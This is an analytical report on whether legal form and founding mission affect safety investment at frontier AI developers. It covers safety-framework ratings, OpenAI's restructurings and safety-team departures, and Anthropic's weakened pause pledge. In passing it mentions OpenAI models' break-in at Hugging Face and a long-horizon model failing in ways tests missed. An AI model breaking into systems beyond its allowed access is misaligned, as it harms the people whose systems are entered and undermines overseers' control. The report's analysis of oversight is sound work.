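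In justifying this indicator, the institute also assumes what a comparison of legal forms should test. It told reviewers that traditional for-profit structures may legally require managers to prioritize shareholders' returns, and that PBC status creates binding constraints. Delaware law gives only limited support to either claim. The evidence sheet for Anthropic contained a long paragraph on its Trust, while Google DeepMind's had a single line.

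Structure probably has only a small direct effect on the scores. If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, structure would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score, and raising its grade from an F to an A would add 0.17 points, much less than the PBCs' 0.46-point lead over Google DeepMind. But reviewers could give structure much more weight.

Leaving out the whole governance domain gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's other five grades are C+, B-, B-, D+ and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3 and 3.3, which average 2.46. OpenAI averages 2.12 and Google DeepMind 2.00. These figures are a little rough because letter grades round the reviewers' averages. The order stays the same, but the PBCs' lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to 0.29 points, from 0.38 with letter grades for all six domains.

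Removing the governance domain helps OpenAI slightly, because it earned only a C there despite its PBC status and nonprofit control. The domain's other three indicators all concern whistleblowing, and reviewers found that OpenAI's whistleblowing record fell short of its policy.

Some circularity may remain after this correction because the reviewers knew which company they were grading, and a reputation for careful governance could have raised a company's grades in other domains. The reviewers criticised the leading companies harshly, which suggests that reputation did not help them much, but only grading without company names could rule out this effect.

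### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and responding to severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit. The researchers took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

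Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, against a median of 18%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes audits, risk officers and board oversight. The table gives results for the five frontier developers in the sample. The last column is the average of the three parts other than governance.

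| Developer | Overall | Governance | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Legal form predicts these ratings better than mission does. Google DeepMind scores 13.5 percentage points below the average of the two PBCs, but only 1.5 points above the average of Meta and xAI. When governance is left out of the score, the gap between Google DeepMind and the PBCs falls to about 8 points. Much of the PBCs' advantage therefore comes from how they organise oversight, which a conventional corporation could copy. For example, Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies to describe an executive risk officer in detail, and corporate law does not prevent Google from appointing one.

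The ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta narrowly ahead, while AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's rating site, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, in which Meta described threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. Ratings that also count published research favour Google DeepMind, which has published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta.

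The framework scores are also somewhat out of date. They cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that weakened its pledge to pause development. The scores also measure promises that companies may not keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

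SaferAI's ratings and the paper counts overlap with the index, so they don't independently confirm it. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, and SaferAI supplied the evidence behind its own ratings. The paper count is the index's indicator for technical safety research. A company that does well on either measure is therefore likely to do well on the index too.

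### From grades to resources

High grades are limited evidence of safety investment because some of the practices that earn them require few resources. A company can publish the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, or sign a voluntary code, with a few days' work. Evaluating a model for dangerous abilities, which can also raise a grade, takes specialists and computing power.

The index also applies the same standards to companies of every size. Two developers that each ran a $20 million testing programme of equal quality would earn the same grade for it, even if one was spending 2% of a $1 billion research budget and the other 0.2% of a $10 billion budget. Grades therefore make large companies look better than a comparison of the share of budget spent on safety would. Google DeepMind, which ranks third, could be spending a much smaller share than Anthropic, or its safety work could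 be so efficient that it needs less money.

Grades can also leave out expensive work. The Future of Life Institute cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. A developer that did excellent safety research in secret would get little credit. Grades in the current harms domain depend partly on incidents, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has more chances to cause one than a company that sells mainly to businesses.

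Outside pressure can also raise a company's grades without changing its priorities. Five developers published fuller safety frameworks, either new or updated, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Two of them, Meta and xAI, have neither a safety mission nor a special legal form.

The institute's evidence includes a few spending figures, all for safety research outside the companies. Google DeepMind's fund for external researchers distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. Anthropic pays for fellowships and gives researchers free use of its models, but the evidence contains no total. The institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at any of the six developers without a safety mission.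 Support for outside research therefore also differs by mission, and the largest published annual sum comes from Google DeepMind, the only mission-founded developer that is a conventional corporation.

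## OpenAI and xAI: companies that changed legal form

Ratings and paper counts compare one developer with another, so any difference between Anthropic and Google can be mistaken for an effect of legal form. OpenAI and xAI have each changed legal form, so each can be compared with its own past. This controls for whatever has stayed the same, such as the company's founders and stated mission.

A developer's safety staff share can be treated as the sum of the effects of the company's lasting character, its legal form and the commercial pressure it faces at the time. Comparing one company before and after a change of form holds its character constant, but commercial pressure may have changed too. Because companies face similar pressure in the same year, even if their characters differ, a second company that kept its form helps to separate the effects of form and pressure. If OpenAI's share fell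 from 8% to 5% after a change of form, while Google DeepMind's fell from 6% to 4%, pressure would explain two of the three points OpenAI lost. Legal form, or something else peculiar to OpenAI, would explain the third.

Companies also choose when to change form, and they often do it because they need money. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders said their restructuring plan was necessary to secure more investment. Financial pressure therefore tends to rise just as the form changes, which can make the new form look worse for safety than it is. There is also no public yearly count of OpenAI's safety staff, so the test has to rely on cruder evidence about which teams closed and who left.

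### OpenAI's legal forms since 2015

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit kept control. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the subsidiary, but OpenAI capped their returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. It did not make the size of the cap clear. If the cap were 20 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $200 million. If the stake grew to $500 million, the nonprofit would get the other $300 million. Such a cap has little effect while returns are far below it, but it gives investors less reason to push for enormous growth.

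In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. OpenAI's legal form did not change, but three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and release it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have received equity in exchange and used it to fund separate charitable projects. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control. The board chair's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), reports that the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC that October.

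OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was much narrower than its original plan, which would have ended nonprofit control. The nonprofit kept control of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee kept its role. Investors gained ordinary stock with no cap on returns, while directors became subject to a PBC's balancing duty and the conditions that the attorneys general had negotiated. Researchers can therefore use the restructuring to study the effects of removing the cap and adding PBC status, but not the effects of ending nonprofit control.

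### Losses before the 2025 restructuring

Within about two years of OpenAI's 2019 change in legal form, a group of its leaders and safety researchers had left to found Anthropic. The timing fits the idea that taking investors' money weakened the original mission, but one group's departure is weak evidence for it.

The Superalignment team lasted from July 2023 until May 2024, when both its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". If he was right that products had been crowding out safety for years, the decline began before the board crisis, which happened only six months before he left.

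By late August, eight more researchers who had worked on the safety of future AGI had left OpenAI. Fortune's list of them includes John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Miles Brundage left in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes his team, AGI Readiness, as working on policies for both the company and society at large. OpenAI closed that team too.

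The nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout these months. Brundage's departure is slightly weaker evidence than Leike's, because it came only two months before OpenAI announced its plan to end that control, and people inside the company may have expected it.

### Reorganisations after the 2025 restructuring

In February 2026, four months after the restructuring, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team. The company had said the team's purpose was to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

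Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in the same month as the closure. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) recounts that she objected to the company's advertising strategy, which she considered incompatible with AI that serves its users. Her resignation was a protest against commercial pressure, but it is little evidence of how many people or chips OpenAI gave to safety research. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported that researchers left Anthropic, which had not changed its legal form, at about the same time.

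Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left a few days after Achiam. His teams moved under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also heads alignment, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Gizmodo remarked that a head of safety always seems to be leaving OpenAI, but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

OpenAI disputes the other closure the press reported that summer. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in August and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain.

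The two accounts differ less than they seem to. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior people in existing teams each take responsibility for one kind of risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the share of OpenAI's staff working on safety probably didn't change. TNW worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. It also gives the opposing argument that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while analysts who sit beside the engineers may get more done.

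### The dismissals and the resignation of October 2026

The press often tells the events of early October as one story, but the dismissals and the resignation are different kinds of evidence.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

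The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group it had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, he says the three were dismissed because they had put safety above the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

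Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing real safety work. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported that Achiam, by then outside the company, argued that the type of information matters most. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what could justify such a drastic step. Until the type of information is known, it would be a mistake to treat the dismissals as either a cut to safety research or a routine leak case.

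Three people are 1.5% of the roughly 200 who, by Zico Kolter's count, work on safety at OpenAI. The indirect effect could be larger. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports the letter's warning that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal. A team that hesitates to talk to outside evaluators contributes less to safety than its headcount suggests, but outsiders can't measure how much less.

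David Robinson's resignation, by contrast, was a protest about safety. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of its current framework for severe risks. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He mainly criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants, and that OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

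Robinson's complaint is about pace and culture, and more safety staff would not necessarily resolve it. His account also bears on the founding mission, which can fade through hiring alone, even if the charter doesn't change. After three and a half years, he counted himself among the longest-serving employees, so most of OpenAI's staff must have joined after ChatGPT made the company a commercial success.

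### Whether the losses followed the changes of form

| Date | Legal form and control | Safety teams and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | |
| 2019 | Capped-profit subsidiary under nonprofit control | Anthropic's founders leave within about two years |
| July 2023 | | Superalignment formed |
| November 2023 | Board fires Altman, who returns | |
| May 2024 | | Superalignment closed; Leike and Sutskever leave |
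| October 2024 | | AGI Readiness closed; Brundage leaves |
| December 2024 | Plan to end nonprofit control | |
| May 2025 | Nonprofit decides to keep control | |
| October 2025 | PBC under nonprofit control | |
| February 2026 | | Mission Alignment closed |
| July 2026 | | Heidecke and Achiam leave; Preparedness split up (closure disputed) |
| October 2026 | | Three researchers dismissed; Robinson resigns |

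OpenAI closed two safety teams in the 27 months between the launch of Superalignment and the restructuring. In the 13 months since, it has closed one, which is about the same rate, or two if the disputed closure of Preparedness counts, which is about double.

Departures are clearer evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Since the restructuring, about seven people are publicly known to have left safety and related roles: Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers. That would be 3.5% of Kolter's 200. The comparison understates the later losses relative to the earlier ones, because Kolter counted many kinds of safety work and junior staff often leave without press coverage. Even so, the worst known loss came while OpenAI was a capped-profit company under full nonprofit control.

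Nonprofit control was therefore not enough to keep a safety team together. A weaker board after November 2023 would explain the timing well, since the Superalignment team collapsed six months later. Commercial pressure, growing since ChatGPT's release a year before the crisis, would also explain it, and fits Leike's remark about a long disagreement slightly better. Neither explanation involves a change of legal form. A conventional company under the same pressure might have lost even more people, or never formed the team.

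### OpenAI's account of its safety work

OpenAI describes these years as a period of growing safety work. Mark Chen, its research chief, said the July reorganisation was needed because "the demands on safety continue to increase". According to Gizmodo, he told Wired that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and with much shorter release cycles, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. That difficulty is a reasonable motive for putting safety and research under one leader. But shorter cycles also leave less time to test each model, which is close to what the racing model predicts.

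OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests and added monitoring of its full sequence of actions before restoring limited access. In August, the company paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

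OpenAI is also giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The programme has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In October, the three dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise of third-party monitors inside the company, and the programme begins to keep that promise.

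None of this shows whether safety's share of resources has grown, because OpenAI also planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had committed a further $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. This spending may reduce the harm that AI-assisted attackers do, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own models safer.

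Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board that month to serve on its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Nonprofit control created the seat he fills, which gives an alignment researcher some formal authority over releases. A conventional company could also give an alignment researcher such a seat, but its board could dissolve the committee.

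### What the Foundation's $25 billion pays for

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. Taylor's announcement gave no time frame, as WTOP reported, and did not divide the sum between the two areas, so the amount for AI resilience is unknown. A large part of the AI resilience programme has little to do with making models safe.

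The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical systems from cyberattack, AI model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. Only model safety clearly matches the work of a developer's own safety teams. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* describes the model safety area as supporting independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on avoiding or detecting safety problems.

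The amount spent on model safety would depend heavily on the missing details. If half of the money went to resilience and a quarter of that half to model safety, model safety would receive about $3.1 billion. That is roughly $310 million a year over ten years, or $63 million a year over fifty.

Actual grants have been much smaller so far. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, resilience and community programmes, and by early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The first resilience grants, in June, totalled more than $130 million, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which cites Altman. If the resilience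 grants were split equally among their four areas, model safety would get $32.5 million.

This money should not count as OpenAI's own safety investment, because it goes mainly to outside organisations and adds nobody to the company's safety teams. The Foundation deals with the company partly as a customer or partner would. On its *Open roles* page, it advertises a job managing the relationship with OpenAI PBC and securing access to the company's models for the Foundation's work. Counting the grants would also make OpenAI's share impossible to compare with Anthropic's or Google's, since no charity of this kind controls either company.

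The Foundation's grants should arguably be counted somewhere. If OpenAI were a conventional corporation, private investors would probably own the Foundation's stake, which was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares. Even $32.5 million for model safety would be more than twice the maximum that Google DeepMind's fund for outside researchers gives in a year. Nonprofit control may therefore have increased safety research overall without increasing it at OpenAI. However, this source of funding makes the Foundation's board less independent. Taylor himself points out that the Foundation's stake gains value as the company succeeds, so a board that slowed the company down could reduce the money available for its own grants.

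### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

xAI's history offers a simpler test, because no nonprofit or trust ever controlled it. Founded as an ordinary company in March 2023, it was a benefit corporation from that April until May 2024, and it merged into SpaceX in February 2026. If benefit status alone raised safety investment, xAI should have had more safety staff during those 13 months than afterwards.

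There is no known count of xAI's safety staff from when it had benefit status. The earliest figure is the four people xAI reported in the summer of 2025, more than a year after it dropped the status. By 2026, outside reviewers could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Ending benefit status could not have caused a fall between those two dates, because both came after it. The merger might have contributed, but xAI also stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, so part of the apparent fall may be due to missing information.

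The status had few other visible effects. Nevada required a yearly report, but it could omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information, so xAI could have complied fully without disclosing its safety spending. The Future of Life Institute's sheet on the company cites the reporting requirement but lists no report. xAI published its safety framework only after giving up the status.

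Outsiders took about 15 months to notice that xAI's benefit status had ended. They would probably have noticed sooner if the status had produced a visible safety programme or a regular public report. This is still a weak test of what benefit status can do in a company that cares about safety. xAI's charter committed the company only to a general benefit to society and the environment, and its directors could have met that commitment without employing any safety researchers.

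## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: safety missions under commercial growth

Unlike OpenAI and xAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have kept the same legal form for years, Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and DeepMind as part of Google. But both have far more money at stake than they once did. If their founders' concern with risk has faded at both companies, commercial pressure is more likely to be the cause than legal form. If it has faded only at DeepMind, Anthropic's legal form may have helped preserve it there.

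### Why Anthropic's founders wanted a large company

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed at OpenAI that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that developers would also need to work on alignment or safety.

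The founders' belief in computing power made growth part of their plan. A company that wants to study the most powerful models usually has to build them, which takes billions of dollars from investors and customers. Anthropic (2026) says it also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its precautions. Rivals have little reason to copy a company that hardly competes with them. Anthropic's commercial growth could therefore mean that the founders' plan is working, or that commercial goals have replaced the mission.

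### Growth up to the stock market listing

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). The valuations below come from the research firm Sacra, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) and the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

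| Date | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion |
| November 2026, at the offer price | More than $1.4 trillion |

The size of Anthropic's workforce is less certain. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts it at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, more than three times the 1,500 from March used in the staff counts above. If 5,000 is right, the 40 alignment and interpretability researchers in the 2025 estimate would be 0.8% of Anthropic's staff, about the same as Google DeepMind's share, instead of 2.7%. Anthropic has probably hired more safety researchers since that estimate, but nobody has published how many.

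Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19. In June, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. They closed their first day just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have thought that Anthropic's mission helps its business, or that it will never cost them much.

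Growth has made safety researchers easier to afford. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Hiring 500 more safety researchers at $1 million each would cost less than 0.4% of that a year.

Computing power is harder to spare. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as it paid more for short-term computing capacity. Safety experiments use the same pool of chips. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic needs to keep growing or raise more money to pay its bills.

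Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Its revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so these customers accounted for between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of these violations are dangerous, but the company would lose some of this income if it enforced its rules more strictly.

Investors and employees also have more to lose. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. Current and former employees could sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares in an offer that began in February. Employees' interests matter because they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

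Anthropic's prospectus shows both its founding concern and the commercial pressure it faces. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

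### What version 3 changed about pausing

Anthropic's main written promise about catastrophic risk is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy originally consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

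Version 3, published on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against governments stealing models, for instance, has moved to the industry recommendations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

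They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but version 2, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, rather than strong ones it could relax, and promises stronger ones only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

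In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses its models' overall danger and explains why it is continuing. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

The new policy gives the Trust a direct role in some safety decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review. These powers go beyond choosing directors but are less secure than that power, because the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

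No version of the policy sets a minimum for safety staff, but the first version called for using 1% of computing power on elicitation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement in October 2024, well before it dropped the pause pledge. The current policy makes one official responsible for ensuring that safety work gets "sufficient resources", but does not define the term.

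### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is close to the racing model, in which a leader can put only as much into safety as its lead allows.

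Anthropic gives three further reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, future models would need some safeguards that no single company could provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

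Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger a pause. They were rather negative about version 3 at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They still worry that the change makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added disclosure. Anthropic still sets its own goals and, in most cases, judges its own progress.

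Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic's timing weakens its defence, although the collective action problem is real. Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, but acknowledges in the policy that this "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at that disadvantage. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A founding mission would have to withstand that kind of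 competitive pressure if founding choices are to persist.

### Refusing the Pentagon and holding back a model

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when "the question of public benefit becomes costly", ABC News reported. Anthropic faced such a test the week it published version 3. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its models, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, losing the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

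The contract, which the Pentagon announced in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. Even if Anthropic had earned all of that in the first quarter of 2026, it would have been only about 4% of that quarter's revenue. The Pentagon later named Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* recounts. This was a larger danger because the label can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products in their defence work, so it threatened sales to many companies as well as to the Pentagon.

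Refusing may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers who shared its concerns, and the company's valuation more than doubled between February and May. But its leaders could not have known in February how the dispute would turn out, so their refusal is good evidence that they were willing to risk money for a principle.

Refusing a customer is weaker evidence of safety investment, because it takes no researchers or chips. The refusal also had limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". When an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

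Anthropic also restricted access to a model called Mythos in the spring of 2026. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic first released a version to the public in June, with added safeguards and under the name Fable 5. The delay probably reduced sales, although quarterly revenue still rose to $11.6 billion. A conventional company might have made the same choice for fear of lawsuits, but Anthropic held the model back after it had dropped its promise to pause.

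Anthropic's largest financial promise is to give at least 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit fund. Its founders have also committed to donate 80% of their wealth. These commitments have little to do with the safety of Anthropic's own models. Like the OpenAI Foundation's grants, they may do a lot of good without increasing safety staff.

### Whether a slowdown would suit the leader

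By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such call was conditional on well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

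Amodei called for a slowdown again in September. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

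David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. An example supports his suspicion. Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful model in January and its closest rival finishes an equal one in April. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic could use its model for research from April, and the rival could use its own from July. Anthropic would still be three months ahead, and it could keep selling to customers in the meantime.

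But Anthropic was not clearly in the lead when Amodei made his September call. Mowshowitz writes that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and that the quality of its models had slipped for a time relative to its rivals'. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all backed the call, and they cannot all have been defending a lead, since Musk's company was behind. A company that is behind could also gain from a slowdown if it hoped to catch up, so a company's position in the race is weak evidence of its motives.

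Anthropic's promise about how it would use a lead is more informative. Under its current policy, if it has developed or will soon develop an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that wanted a slowdown to protect its lead would not promise to use up the lead this way.

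That promise may never take effect, however. The model would have to match all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers well enough to replace them at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether rivals were close, and in a tight race it could honestly conclude that the condition did not apply.

A slowdown would also be financially risky for Anthropic, since it has promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing power whether or not its models improve quickly. The objection is therefore too simple, but the calls are still only weak evidence of commitment. Supporting a law that binds everyone requires little sacrifice until the law passes, and OpenAI paused some of its own training in August while Anthropic said it had no need to.

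### What DeepMind's founders obtained from Google

DeepMind's founders were also worried about risk before they had a product to sell. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), two years before he founded the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the founders' request, it also agreed to set up an ethics board and promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

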